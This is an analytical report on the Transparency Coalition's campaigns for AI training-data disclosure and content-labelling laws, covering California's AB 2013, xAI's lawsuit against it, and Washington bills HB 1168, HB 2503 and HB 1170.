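# The Transparency Coalition's campaigns for state AI laws outside California

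## The coalition and the California law it took to other states

The Transparency Coalition, also written Transparency Coalition.AI or TCAI, is a nonprofit advocacy group in Seattle that urges American state legislatures to regulate artificial intelligence. Its first cause was training data, meaning the text, images, sound and other material that developers use to build an AI model. In September 2024 California became the first state to require developers of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, to publish a summary of their training data. The coalition had supported the law, known by its bill number, AB 2013, and then began urging other states to adopt the same rule and several related ones.

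By February 2025 the Transparency Coalition claimed to be working with legislators on eleven bills in six states: California, Nebraska, New Mexico, Texas, Virginia and Washington (*Legislative update*, 2025). Its count did not distinguish between drafting a bill, testifying for it and endorsing it. A founder had testified for two bills in Washington and a policy adviser for one in New Mexico, while in Nebraska the coalition only supported four bills that senators had introduced at the governor's request.

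### People, structure and money

Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha started the group in October 2023, according to *A call for AI data transparency* (Gillam, 2024), a profile for the University of Washington's electrical engineering department. Eleveld is a former Navy submarine officer who ran Ekata, an identity-verification company that Mastercard bought in 2021. Jaisimha has a doctorate from that department and worked at Microsoft, Amazon and RealNetworks before founding a company that applied machine learning to mobile advertising. They told the Seattle technology site GeekWire that the idea came from a fireside conversation on a camping trip. Steve Wimmer, the adviser who testified in New Mexico, previously worked in product design and hospital IT, according to the Transparency Coalition's *TCAI Experts* page.

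The coalition began as a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. According to its *About us* page, it now has a 501(c)(3) charity for research and public education and a 501(c)(4), the Transparency Coalition Action Fund, for lobbying. Both have directors with long careers in business. The Transparency Coalition (2025) announced in May that Yoko Miyashita, a former general counsel of the photo-licensing company Getty Images, had joined the charity's board and that Casey Mock, who once ran state and local tax policy at Amazon, had joined the Action Fund's board.

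There is little public information about the coalition's funding. Eleveld told GeekWire that he and his wife were providing the seed money, but the site gave no figure. The Transparency Coalition's *Support us* page names no donors and states that donations do not influence its positions. Grantable's *Transparency Coalition Ai*, a profile drawn from tax filings, shows one grant of $32,500 in 2025 from the Hug Morenz Foundation for Media Literacy. Such filings appear late, and records of foundation grants would not include gifts from individuals.

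### The case for disclosure

In Gillam's profile, Jaisimha says that generative models take in huge amounts of uncurated material, including copyrighted work, paywalled pages, personal websites and even child sexual abuse imagery. He blames this for models' false or distorted answers, and expects a model with a curated, documented dataset to give fewer of them. Eleveld told GeekWire that if developers had to license their data, it would become part of their cost of goods, and they would build smaller models for specific purposes, such as detecting pancreatic cancer. He thinks that would be better for society.

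AB 2013 does not require anyone to curate data or pay for it. A published summary can have an effect only through customers who choose between products, rights holders who find grounds for a claim, or legislators who decide to require more.

The coalition often compares disclosure to the ingredients list on a can of soup. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds the comparison less reassuring, because food labelling itself needs money, authority and inspectors to keep labels accurate. The paper identifies an "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and the means of checking whether it is accurate. AI's technical complexity makes checking harder. An inspector can have soup tested in a laboratory, but no comparable test would let an outsider recover the full list of what went into a model.

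### What AB 2013 requires

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's June analysis, *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), calls the bill "author-sponsored", which in Sacramento means that no outside group brought it to Irwin. The analysis lists the coalition among nine supporters, alongside the California Labor Federation and the Concept Art Association. Jaisimha also testified for the bill in the Assembly, according to the Transparency Coalition's *An independent voice for sensible AI policy*. This evidence suggests that the coalition supported the bill but did not draft it.

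The duty falls on the developer, which the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) defines as any person, company, or state or local agency that designs, codes, produces or "substantially modifies" an AI system for the public to use. It applies to any system released since 1 January 2022, even if the system is free. Substantial modification includes fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The law firm Goodwin (2025) warned that this could cover a vast number of businesses that only build on the leading models.

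Suppose a small company fine-tunes someone else's language model to answer gardening questions and offers it free on a public website. The table lists the twelve items of the required summary and what this company might post for each.

| What the summary must cover | The gardening company's entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Our own articles; posts from a public gardening forum; a seed catalogue from a publisher |
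| 2. How the data serve the system's purpose | They teach plant names and the way growers phrase questions |
| 3. Number of data points (ranges allowed) | 1–5 million posts; about 40,000 articles and catalogue entries |
| 4. Types of data points | Unlabelled text |
| 5. Any copyright, trademark or patent protection | Yes, copyrighted text |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Catalogue licensed; forum posts not |
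| 7. Personal information | Yes, usernames and some locations |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | No |
| 9. Cleaning or processing, and why | We removed duplicates and spam to improve answers |
| 10. Period of collection | March 2023 to June 2025; collection has ended |
| 11. Date of first use | July 2025 |
| 12. Use of synthetic (artificially generated) data | Yes, 20,000 practice questions |

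A forum member who read this would learn that the company had taken posts from the forum without a licence, but not whether her own were among them. If the company had written "publicly available online discussions" for the first item, she could not have identified the forum. Whether the law permits such a vague entry is still in dispute.

The bill's wording became looser as it went through the legislature. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that "high-level summary" replaced an earlier requirement for a description of each dataset. The June 2024 version covered all AI systems and required sample values from the data, while the final act covers only generative AI and requires general characteristics. Industry groups had wanted it loosened further. TechNet and its allies asked the legislature to confine the bill to high-risk systems, and Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group,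 argued that disclosure would expose business strategy. Chamber of Progress also objected that the phrase "but not be limited to", which remains in the final act, left companies unsure what else they had to disclose.

The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is flying aircraft in the national airspace, and systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal entity. Developers of all other systems had to post the required documentation by 1 January 2026, and must do so again before each new release or substantial modification.

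AB 2013 contains no penalty and creates no right to sue. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) and an Assembly committee's analysis both identify California's general Unfair Competition Law as the likely way to enforce it. The state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor compliance. The Transparency Coalition's *How to Format an AI Training Data Declaration* similarly argues that once publication is compulsory, a developer who lies in a summary breaks the law. This would give consumers and competitors something to act on, though they would first have to discover the lie.

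### The coalition's own proposals and a second California template

The coalition addresses the vagueness of a "high-level summary" with a form it calls a Data Declaration, which has sixteen fields for each dataset. Several match the statute, such as owner, size, collection period and synthetic data. Others go beyond it and cover the name of the licence, whether the developer relies on a claim of fair use, whether people opted in to the use of their personal information, and whether the developer anonymised that information before training. In effect, the form restores the dataset-by-dataset description that California's legislators had given up.

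The Transparency Coalition's *AI Transparency For the Greater Good* presents the form as the only template that fully complies with AB 2013. That seems overstated, because the form has no field for aggregate consumer information (item 8) and, apart from the question about anonymising, none for cleaning and processing (item 9). A careful developer could include both in the free-text description.

Two further proposals deal with the forum member's problem. The Transparency Coalition's *TCAI urges adoption of 'Do Not Train' data and Training Data Request* page sets them out:

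- A Training Data Verification Request lets a content owner ask a developer whether a particular work is in a model's training data.
- A Training Data Deletion Request lets the owner ask the developer to remove it.

Copyright owners could file either request, and so could individuals whose personal information is in the dataset. The developer would have 30 days to respond.

The coalition sees no technical obstacle to verification and cites two search tools that already do something similar, one for the Books3 collection of books and one for LAION-5B, a large set of images. Outsiders could build those tools because they had access to the datasets. With a private dataset, the owner of a work has to rely on the developer to search it and report the result truthfully. The coalition concedes that deletion is harder, because a trained model cannot simply unlearn a work and removal has to wait until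 the developer next retrains it. According to a commentary from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, even a model retrained without the deleted item might produce the same output. A deletion right could still be worth having for someone who wants payment or control over future use, but it looks weak as a privacy protection. California's AB 412, a copyright bill introduced in February 2025, included the verification request but not the deletion request.

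California also supplied a template for labelling AI output. SB 942, by State Senator Josh Becker, requires generative AI providers with more than one million users to embed provenance data, which shows where a file came from and whether AI made or altered it, and to offer the public a tool for detecting that data. The coalition supported this bill too, but did not propose it. In *State of Washington Looks to Make AI More Transparent*, Kemp (2025) recounts proposing the bill and helping to draft it, and adds that technology lobbyists ended up not opposing it.

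### Compliance and the xAI lawsuit

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documentation by 1 January 2026, in varying detail, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. OpenAI published a short summary that touches on each of the twelve items, and Goodwin (2026) describes Anthropic's document as more structured. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic both described their data broadly and did not list individual datasets. OpenAI groups the sources for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Ervin Cohen & Jessup say a single collective summary is arguably contrary to the law's text and purpose, though no court has ruled on the question.

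Elon Musk's xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to obey. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court for central California refused to block enforcement while the case went on. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue, partly because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it, PPC Land reported. But he found the trade-secret claim too abstract.

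The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces long passages of Bernal's order on the other two claims. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products, so he applied an intermediate test, under which the state must show that a law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He dismissed the suggestion that no consumer could use the information. On vagueness, he thought the list of items made "high-level summary" clear enough.

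The state's win was narrower than the headline suggests. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on its First Amendment claim, but not a likelihood, and that evidence might still show that the summaries are of little use to consumers. He also left open whether a company must account for systems it has licensed from others, the question that would matter most to the gardening company.

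xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where it is asking for strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. It says that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI has meanwhile posted a summary of its own, which according to Popular AI also names only broad groups of sources. If that summary is adequate, it is hard to see what secret the company has lost; if it is not, the law demands more than most developers have so far given. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyers where its power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November. The duty to publish remains in force, and the district court has paused its own proceedings until the appeal is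 over.

The outcome could affect the coalition's campaigns in other states. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide to the case by a research group that supports the law, predicts that a broad ruling against the state would discourage similar laws elsewhere. Washington is the most exposed because it is also in the Ninth Circuit.

### Work outside California in 2024

Washington was also the first state outside California where the coalition worked. In March 2024 Governor Jay Inslee signed a bill creating a state task force on AI, whose tasks included considering how to regulate training data. According to Gillam's profile, published the next month, this was a significant victory for the coalition, which had urged the legislators involved to include the subject. That claim of influence comes from a friendly profile of one of the founders. The Washington State Legislature's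 *Final Bill Report E2SSB 5838* (2024) records that the state attorney general requested the bill.

The Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force eventually sided with the coalition. Its *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Interim Report*, issued in December 2025, recommended that developers publish information on the provenance, quality, quantity and diversity of their training datasets. By then, legislators had been considering HB 1168, a Washington version of AB 2013, for most of a year.

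There is no known record of the coalition working on a bill in any other state during the 2024 sessions. In April 2024, Gillam mentioned approaches to legislators only in Washington and California, and GeekWire named the same two states in its article on the new group.

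## Washington's training-data bills, 2025 and 2026

Washington legislators considered two bills modelled on AB 2013. The House technology committee passed HB 1168 in January 2025 and a successor, HB 2503, a year later. Neither got past the House Appropriations Committee, which weighs what bills would cost the state.

### HB 1168 as filed

Representative Clyde Shavers, a Democrat whose district includes Whidbey Island, prefiled HB 1168 on 6 January 2025. One of his three co-sponsors, Cindy Ryu, chaired the technology committee. The coalition had been involved since at least the previous month, when the Transparency Coalition's *Washington State AI Task Force raises AI transparency, accountability as priorities* mentioned work with state lawmakers to craft bills on California's model. The Transparency Coalition's *Two AI transparency bills get first hearing in Washington legislature* (2025)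 describes close work with Shavers and Ryu "in shaping the bills". Neither source identifies wording that the coalition supplied. The bill needed little new drafting, because the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1168* (2025) repeats AB 2013's twelve items, its three exemptions and its deadline of 1 January 2026 almost word for word.

The main addition was a penalty of $5,000 per violation. The attorney general could sue developers to collect it, and each day counted as a separate violation. A developer that posted nothing for 30 days would owe $150,000, and after a year it would owe $1,825,000. If the developer had two undocumented systems, the attorney general could have argued that each was a separate violation, which would double the month's penalty to $300,000. A company the size of OpenAI could afford these penalties, but a small gardening company that fine-tunes someone else's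 model, which the bill also covered, probably could not.

### Objections in committee

The technology committee heard the bill on 17 January. Jaisimha, Shavers and three other witnesses testified for it. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1168* (2025), the opponents came from four trade groups: the Association of Washington Business, the Washington Technology Industry Association, the Washington Retail Association and TechNet. Robert Singleton of Chamber of Progress was the only witness listed as neither for nor against. The testimony summarised under that heading included a request for changes to prevent "spurious litigation", but also a comparison of training data to a nutritional label, much as the coalition does.

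The opponents objected to a private right of action, although the bill had none and left enforcement to the attorney general. They also wanted the legislature to wait for the state's AI Task Force. The Washington State AI Task Force (2024) had made one recommendation by then, and its subcommittees were only beginning to work on transparency. Two of the opposing witnesses, Kelly Fukai of the technology association and Crystal Leatherman of the retailers, served on the Task Force during 2025. Ryu would not wait for the Task Force or Congress. "Those are not viable options for me," she said at the hearing, Richmond reported in *AI bills aim at transparency, protection of intellectual property*.

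Stephanie Barnard, the committee's senior Republican, proposed letting California go first and complained that Washington's developers would get less time to comply than California's had. California's developers had fifteen months between the governor's signature and the deadline, while HB 1168 could not have taken effect until about five months before the same deadline. But any developer with users in both states already had to prepare nearly the same summary for California by that day. The shorter period would have hurt only companies that offered their systems in Washington but not in California, and there cannot have been many.

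The argument over trade secrets was harder to settle. Rose Feliciano of TechNet warned that the bill could force companies to reveal them, and Barb Rhoads-Weaver, a data-protection lawyer, told GeekWire that neither California's law nor Washington's bill exempted them. Supporters answered that many models use the same datasets and differ because of the ingenuity that goes into building them. Jaisimha added that companies that scrape the web already keep records of what they take. Those records would make the summary cheap to produce, but companies could still have sound reasons to keep the information private.

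Representative Joshua Penner, a Republican, offered a version with trade-secret protection, and the committee voted it down. Shelley Kloba, the Democratic vice chair, called the protection a "loophole" that would let companies hide any data they chose to label a secret. An exemption that a regulator or court could review would have met part of her objection, but it would have meant more work for the reviewers.

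### What the committee changed

On 28 January the committee passed a substitute, a rewritten version that replaces the original, by eight votes to five on party lines. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1168* (2025) limits the duty to those "primarily engaged" in building or substantially modifying AI systems for commercial distribution or public use. It leaves out anyone who builds a system only for internal use or research, and companies that use another firm's model through an application programming interface (API) without substantially modifying it. A seed merchant with a fine-tuned gardening chatbot would probably not have been covered, because AI is not its main business, but a start-up that sold only the chatbot would have been.

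The substitute also cut the summary from twelve items to ten. Developers would no longer have had to state the period of collection or whether the data included material under copyright, trademark or patent. The second deletion was a loss because Richmond's article presents the bill as a way for people to act when developers use their intellectual property without permission. Ian Crosby, a Seattle lawyer, had already complained to GeekWire that the original bill did too little to help rights holders find out whether a developer had used their works. After the change, they would have had to infer what they could from the named sources and from whether the developer had licensed the data.

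Penalties became $5,000 for each day "of being in violation of this chapter", which seems to rule out multiplying them by the number of systems. If the attorney general thought a violation could be corrected, the developer would have 45 days after a warning to correct it. A developer warned on the thirtieth day of a violation would now pay nothing if it posted its summary six weeks later, because the state could not sue. If it ignored the warning, the attorney general could sue once the violation had lasted 75 days. The penalty by then would be $375,000, assuming that the days before the warning count.

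### Why HB 1168 stopped in Appropriations

The Appropriations Committee heard the bill on 25 February, and Jaisimha testified again. The committee did not vote on the bill by 28 February, the deadline for bills to leave the fiscal committees. The Transparency Coalition's *Tech lobby and a tight budget end bid for Washington State AI* (2025) attributes the bill's failure to industry lobbying and the cost of enforcement. It also credits the coalition with "input" into the bill.

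The coalition reported the attorney general's estimates of that cost and set them against a forecast state shortfall of $10–15 billion for 2025–2027.

| Two-year budget period | Estimated cost of enforcement |
|---|---|
| 2025–2027 | $1.6 million |
| 2027–2029 | $1 million |
| 2029–2031 | $0.5 million |

The first figure is roughly one dollar in every 6,000 to 9,000 of the shortfall, so dropping the bill would have made no visible difference to the deficit. But the committee could not fund all of the many small bills before it, and a new duty for the attorney general was easy to put off. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists separate fiscal notes for the original and the substitute. The coalition did not specify which version its figures came from, which matters a little because a cure period adds work for the attorney general's staff.

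The cost of HB 1168 also gave its opponents a second committee in which to stop it. A bill with no cost could have advanced without going through Appropriations, where opponents could stop HB 1168 without winning a vote.

There is good evidence of industry opposition, though it does not quite match the coalition's description. The coalition says Microsoft and Amazon "made their presence felt", but the House report lists only trade groups, and no witness from either company, at the January hearing. Large companies often lobby through such groups or in private meetings, so their absence from the witness list proves little. The coalition also blames "a few key Democrats" on the Appropriations Committee but does not name them, and the claim cannot be checked against a voting record because there was no vote.

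HB 1170, Shavers's companion bill on labelling AI content, offers a better test because it became law in March 2026, when money was again short. The Washington Retail Association's *AI bills signed into law as Olympia's focus on artificial intelligence grows* (2026) reports that the retailers first opposed the bill, then moved to neutral after Shavers negotiated changes with the retailers, the Association of Washington Business, TechNet and the technology association. The same four groups had testified against HB 1168. The two bills differ in other ways, so the comparison is not decisive, but it suggests that a tight budget alone was not enough to kill an AI bill and that the trade groups' position mattered a good deal.

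### The Task Force discusses the bill

On 18 July 2025 Shavers, a member of the Task Force, presented both bills to it. The Transparency Coalition's *Washington State AI Task Force works on getting transparency and disclosure right* (2025) describes the meeting. Leah Koshiyama of the business-software company Salesforce wanted a firm line between developers and the companies that build services on their models. She thought the duty belonged with "the OpenAIs, the Anthropics". Leatherman worried that a retailer that made a back-end change to an AI tool could become a developer without meaning to. The substitute had partly addressed both concerns, but its definition of substantial modification still covered fine-tuning, which many business customers do.

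Ryan Harkins of Microsoft raised a different problem, suggesting that California's law might contain a "structural error" because it covers the data used to train AI *systems* when it should cover the data used to train *models*. ChatGPT is a system, while GPT-4 is one of the models OpenAI has built it on. The distinction hardly matters when one company makes both, but a company that builds a product on another's licensed model may know only about the data it added itself. A duty to document the training of the whole system could therefore require information it does not have. Judge Bernal later left much the same question open in the xAI case.

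Sean DeWitz of the Washington Hospitality Association thought a threshold of one million monthly users was too low. According to the coalition's account, Shavers replied that the threshold in HB 1168 was one million users in Washington State, so the bill would reach companies like OpenAI, Meta and Google, not small businesses. But HB 1168 had no such threshold, either as filed or in the substitute, so small developers could not have relied on his assurance. The figure comes from the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1170* (2025), which applies to systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. GeekWire's article on the two bills had attributed the threshold to HB 1170. Shavers may have confused the two bills or been describing a change he planned to make.

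The Task Force endorsed the principle of disclosure on 25 September, by fourteen votes to one with two abstentions. Koshiyama, Harkins and Leatherman were among the co-chairs of the joint subcommittee that had prepared the recommendation, so it did not come from a panel of the industry's critics. The subcommittee had also taken advice from the coalition, among other research and policy groups. The Washington State AI Task Force published the result in its December interim report, which asks the legislature to require developers to disclose:

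- the source of the data and how the developer acquired it;
- the quantity and types of data;
- how the developer prepared and annotated the data;
- how well the data represent different demographic groups, content types and languages.

The last item goes beyond HB 1168, as does a companion recommendation that developers explain how they check data for bias and handle sensitive personal information. But the list does not mention copyright, and the Task Force attached to both recommendations the trade-secret protection that the technology committee had rejected in January.

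### HB 2503

When the legislature met again in January 2026, HB 1168 went back to the technology committee, where it stayed. Shavers introduced a new bill, HB 2503, with six co-sponsors. In July 2025 the coalition had called HB 1168 a priority and expected a revised version, but no known document shows that the coalition helped write HB 2503.

House Bill 2503 (2026) responds to most of the objections from 2025. The table compares it with the two versions of HB 1168.

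| | HB 1168 as filed | HB 1168 substitute | HB 2503 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Anyone who builds or substantially modifies an AI system for the public | Those primarily engaged in such work | The same, but not public bodies or tribal nations |
| Items in the summary | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Copyright item | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trade-secret protection | No | No | Yes |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; $5,000 per violation, each day separate | Attorney general; $5,000 per day, usually after 45 days to correct | Consumer Protection Act |
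| Minimum number of users | None | None | None |
| First deadline | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

HB 2503 responds most clearly to Leatherman's concern about accidental developers. Under the bill, a company that deploys someone else's system makes a "substantial modification" only if it deliberately changes the system in a way that materially alters its functionality or performance and that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen. Developers of general-purpose language models expect customers to adapt them to particular subjects, so even the gardening start-up would have a good argument that it did not have to provide a summary. The bill does less to address Harkins's point, because it still ties the duty to systems, although its definition of generative AI now mentions the underlying foundation model.

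HB 2503 requires developers to comply according to the "generally acknowledged state of the art" without compromising their intellectual property or trade secrets. Kloba, who had objected to Penner's version, co-sponsored this one. The clause does not specify who decides what counts as a secret, so a developer could have named only broad groups of sources and left the state or a private plaintiff to challenge it in court. The required summary is also a little looser, covering "sources" rather than "sources or owners".

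The biggest change was in enforcement. HB 2503 drops the daily penalty and the cure period and makes a violation an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which allows private lawsuits as well as action by the attorney general. Jon Pincus, who writes a privacy newsletter, pointed this out in his testimony for the bill and argued in *HB 2503 (AI Training data)* that private suits were especially important because the attorney general's office was short of money.

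The trade groups had opposed a private right of action in 2025, when the bill did not contain one, and now it effectively did. In *Washington Legislature Grapples with Slew of Bills Regulating AI*, Sundberg (2026) reported that the technology industry was lobbying to remove private suits from every AI bill of the session. She noted that removing them could make a bill more expensive, since the attorney general would have to enforce it alone, and that cure periods also add to the cost. It was therefore difficult for Shavers to make the bill both cheaper for the state and easier for the industry to accept.

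The technology committee heard HB 2503 on 21 January and passed a substitute on 28 January. According to BillTrack50 (2026), the substitute added a duty to describe the steps taken to remove child sexual abuse material from the data. Pincus had opened his testimony with that subject, citing Stanford researchers' 2023 discovery of such material in an image database used to train many systems. The bill went to Appropriations on 30 January. FastDemocracy's *HB 2503* (2026) shows no action after that date, whereas HB 1168 had received a hearing in that committee.

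The bill still faced budget review after the switch to the Consumer Protection Act. The Washington State Legislature's *Committee Documents* (2026) for the January hearing include a final fiscal note. It is unclear whether the cost, the private lawsuits or the short 60-day session did most to stop HB 2503. Both bills lapsed with the two-year legislature, so a sponsor who wants to try again in 2027 will have to introduce a new one.

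### The final report and the prospects for 2027

The Task Force published its final report on 1 July 2026. According to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General (2026), the Task Force made eleven recommendations over two years, and legislators introduced bills on eight and enacted four in whole or in part. Training-data disclosure was not among the four. *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report* (Brewer, 2026), a lobbyist's summary for an association of insurance agents, lists it among the proposals that stalled.

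By then Ryu, one of the bill's two main supporters in the House, had left to run for the state Senate. Shavers, the other, was consulting on a draft for 2027 that would give AI developers some protection from product-liability claims if they test for risks and disclose the ones they know about. Brewer does not mention a new training-data bill among his plans.

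## Washington's laws on AI content labels and chatbots

For the 2026 sessions, the coalition's Action Fund offered state lawmakers four model bills to adapt and introduce, covering chatbot safety, labels on AI-generated content, the protection of people's likenesses and product liability. None covered training-data disclosure, the coalition's first cause, and the coalition has given no known public explanation. The failure of HB 1168 in 2025 may have discouraged the coalition, but that cannot be the whole reason, because it kept labelling on its list even though HB 1170, Washington's labelling bill, stalled in the same session.

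Washington passed two bills that the coalition had testified for: HB 1170 and HB 2225, which covers companion chatbots. Governor Bob Ferguson signed both on 24 March 2026, according to the Washington Governor's Office's *Bill actions* (2026). Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* reports that a separate new law lets people sue over unauthorised AI-generated uses of their voice or image. That law covers the same subject as the coalition's likeness model, but there is no known record that the coalition had a part in it.

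### HB 1170 reaches the Senate

Shavers based HB 1170 on SB 942, California's labelling law, and filed it a year before the coalition meant its model bills to be used. At the first hearing, in January 2025, Kemp told the House technology committee that the bill would write into law a promise large technology companies had made in 2023 to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images. According to the Transparency Coalition, Jaisimha said the bill was already satisfied by existing standards from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body led by Adobe, Microsoft and other large companies. The committee passed the bill on party lines, but it did not reach the House floor that year.

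The original bill required large providers of generative AI to offer a free "AI detection tool" and to put a hidden, or "latent", disclosure in every image, video and audio clip. According to the Washington State Legislature's *HB 1170 House Bill Analysis*, this disclosure had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible.

Harkins, of Microsoft, suggested changes to the bill at the Task Force's meeting in July 2025. He said many tools that estimate whether AI made a file are inaccurate, whereas a tool can reliably check whether a file contains cryptographically signed metadata. He therefore preferred the term "provenance detection tool". Because metadata is often easy to strip, he wanted disclosures to be "difficult to remove or recoverable". He also wanted creators to be free to include their own names, since viewers might trust a picture more if they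 knew a newspaper had made it.

The Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), which the technology committee passed on 16 January 2026, adopts all three suggestions. It also replaces the threshold of one million users with two tests that only a handful of the largest developers would meet. A provider would have to use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and have annual revenue above $500 million.

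Jaisimha testified again at the January hearing. He told the committee that "things have only been worse" since the previous year, according to the Washington State Standard's *How Washington state lawmakers want to regulate AI*. Yale Moon, a high-school senior who makes AI images for fun, asked for a clear line between real and artificial content.

The House passed the bill by 56 votes to 37 on 13 February. In the Washington House Democrats' statement *House Passes Shavers’ bill on AI content notification* (2026), Shavers said that people deserve a clear notice "every time" AI makes or changes something. However, his bill required only a hidden disclosure every time and let the person making the content decide whether to add a visible one.

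### What the Senate removed

The Senate rewrote most of the bill. The table compares the House's version, as summarised in the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026), with the session law, *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026).

| | House version, February 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers above the computing threshold with revenue over $500 million | Producers of image, audio or video generators with more than 1 million monthly users |
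| Free detection tool | Yes | No |
| Visible label | Provider must offer it as an option | No duty |
| Hidden data | Provider, system and version, date and time, unique identifier | Enough for a user to assess whether the provider's system made or materially altered the content |
| Resistance to removal | Difficult to remove, or recoverable, where technically feasible | "Commercially and technically reasonable" methods |
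| Licensed systems | Licensees must keep the ability to add hidden disclosures | Business-to-business uses and licensing exempt |
| Who can sue | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Start date | 1 January 2028 | 1 February 2027 |

Suppose someone uses a popular image generator to fake a photograph of a flooded street, and a neighbour wants to check it. Under the House version, she could have uploaded the picture to the provider's free tool and, if the hidden disclosure had survived, learned which system made it and when. Under the enacted law, the picture should still contain some provenance data, but she has to find her own way to read it. The provider could argue that the data it chose to include satisfies the law if some generally available program can read it.

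Even the House version would have helped her only if she guessed the right company. Consumer Reports (2026) raised this problem in a letter to the technology committee and urged it to make large social media sites and search engines show users the hidden information. California added that duty in 2025 through a companion law, AB 853. The coalition's model labelling bill also includes a duty on platforms, but neither version of HB 1170 does. This omission probably matters more than the loss of the detection tool, because SB 942 already requires such a tool in California, and one on a public website would be just as useful to someone in Seattle.

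The House version required a provider to include a hidden disclosure, and the phrase "technically feasible and reasonable" limited only the details the disclosure had to convey. The enacted law requires provenance data only "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable", so a provider could defend an unlabelled image on grounds of cost as well as technology. The law also treats the use of a common standard such as C2PA's as sufficient protection against removal, even if users can strip the data.

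The law is also weak on licensing. Consumer Reports had complained that the bill required licensees to keep the ability to label content but not to use it. The Senate responded by exempting business-to-business licensing altogether. If a large developer licenses its image model to a photo app with 300,000 users, the law doesn't require the developer to make the app label its pictures, and the app is too small to be required to label them itself.

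The Senate strengthened the bill in two ways. An image company with three million monthly users and $50 million in revenue falls under the enacted law, but the House version would not have covered it. The law also takes effect eleven months earlier than the House version would have.

### How the trade groups came to accept it

Amy Harris of the Washington Technology Industry Association opposed HB 1170 at three hearings in 2026, the last of them before the Senate's environment and technology committee on 20 February. A week later she testified for it before Ways and Means, the Senate's budget committee. Rose Feliciano of TechNet, who had taken neither side in January, supported it too.

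Between the two hearings, the first committee removed the detection tool and the detailed hidden disclosure, protected trade secrets and capped penalties at $100,000 per provider. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026) reports that supporters at the second hearing backed the bill because it now focused on large public providers, adopted a reasonable standard, accepted frameworks already in commercial use and gave developers time to prepare. The committee had just shortened that preparation time, so the trade groups evidently cared more about what they would have to build than about when they would have to build it.

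The Washington Retail Association took a neutral position but valued the focus on large providers, the limits on business-to-business coverage and the exclusions for some consumer services. The law exempts sites that offer only games or "interactive experiences", which include online shops.

That committee's version counted only users in Washington, a state of about eight million people, so a system would have needed roughly one resident in eight to reach the million-user threshold. The enacted law counts users anywhere, provided that consumers in Washington can use the system. It also drops the $100,000 cap, and penalties follow the state's Consumer Protection Act. The attorney general's office had warned Ways and Means that its enforcement costs would be higher unless the bill restored the office's investigative tools and its ability to recover costs.

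The Senate passed the bill by 46 votes to 3 on 4 March, and the House accepted the amendments by 55 to 38 on 11 March. The House margin had hardly changed, so the amendments seem to have won over the lobbyists but few of the representatives who had voted no.

The Senate also created a new opponent for the bill by requiring government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, even when that would be obvious. In July 2025 Shavers had called the bill's exemption for government "common sense", saying the state does not build such models. The Association of Washington Cities' *Action needed* (2026) asked members to lobby the House to reject the Senate's version as an unfunded mandate. *March 2026 Privacy Points* (2026), from WaTech, the state's technology agency, called the duty a "surprise addition". The cost should be modest for a town with one chatbot on its website,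 because a plain notice or a link to one is enough.

### Free speech and feasibility

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, continued to oppose HB 1170. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* argues that a state compels speech when it forces a developer to add even hidden metadata to an image. The courts let governments require plain factual disclosures in advertising and similar commercial speech to prevent deception. FIRE objects that HB 1170 also covers art, parody and political comment, and is not aimed at any specific harm. John Coleman testified for the group in both chambers and was among the opponents at the February Senate hearing. The staff summary of the opponents' testimony includes the complaint that the bill would embed the government's message "inside user speech".

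Supporters at that hearing replied that the bill restricts no content and requires only a true statement, as consumer protection law often does. That answers part of the objection, but Judge Bernal's treatment of training-data summaries as commercial speech would be harder to extend to data inside someone's satirical video. However, FIRE wrote about the 2025 bill, which was more detailed than the enacted law. The enacted law places no duty on the video's maker and does not require the data to identify anyone, which should make it easier to defend.

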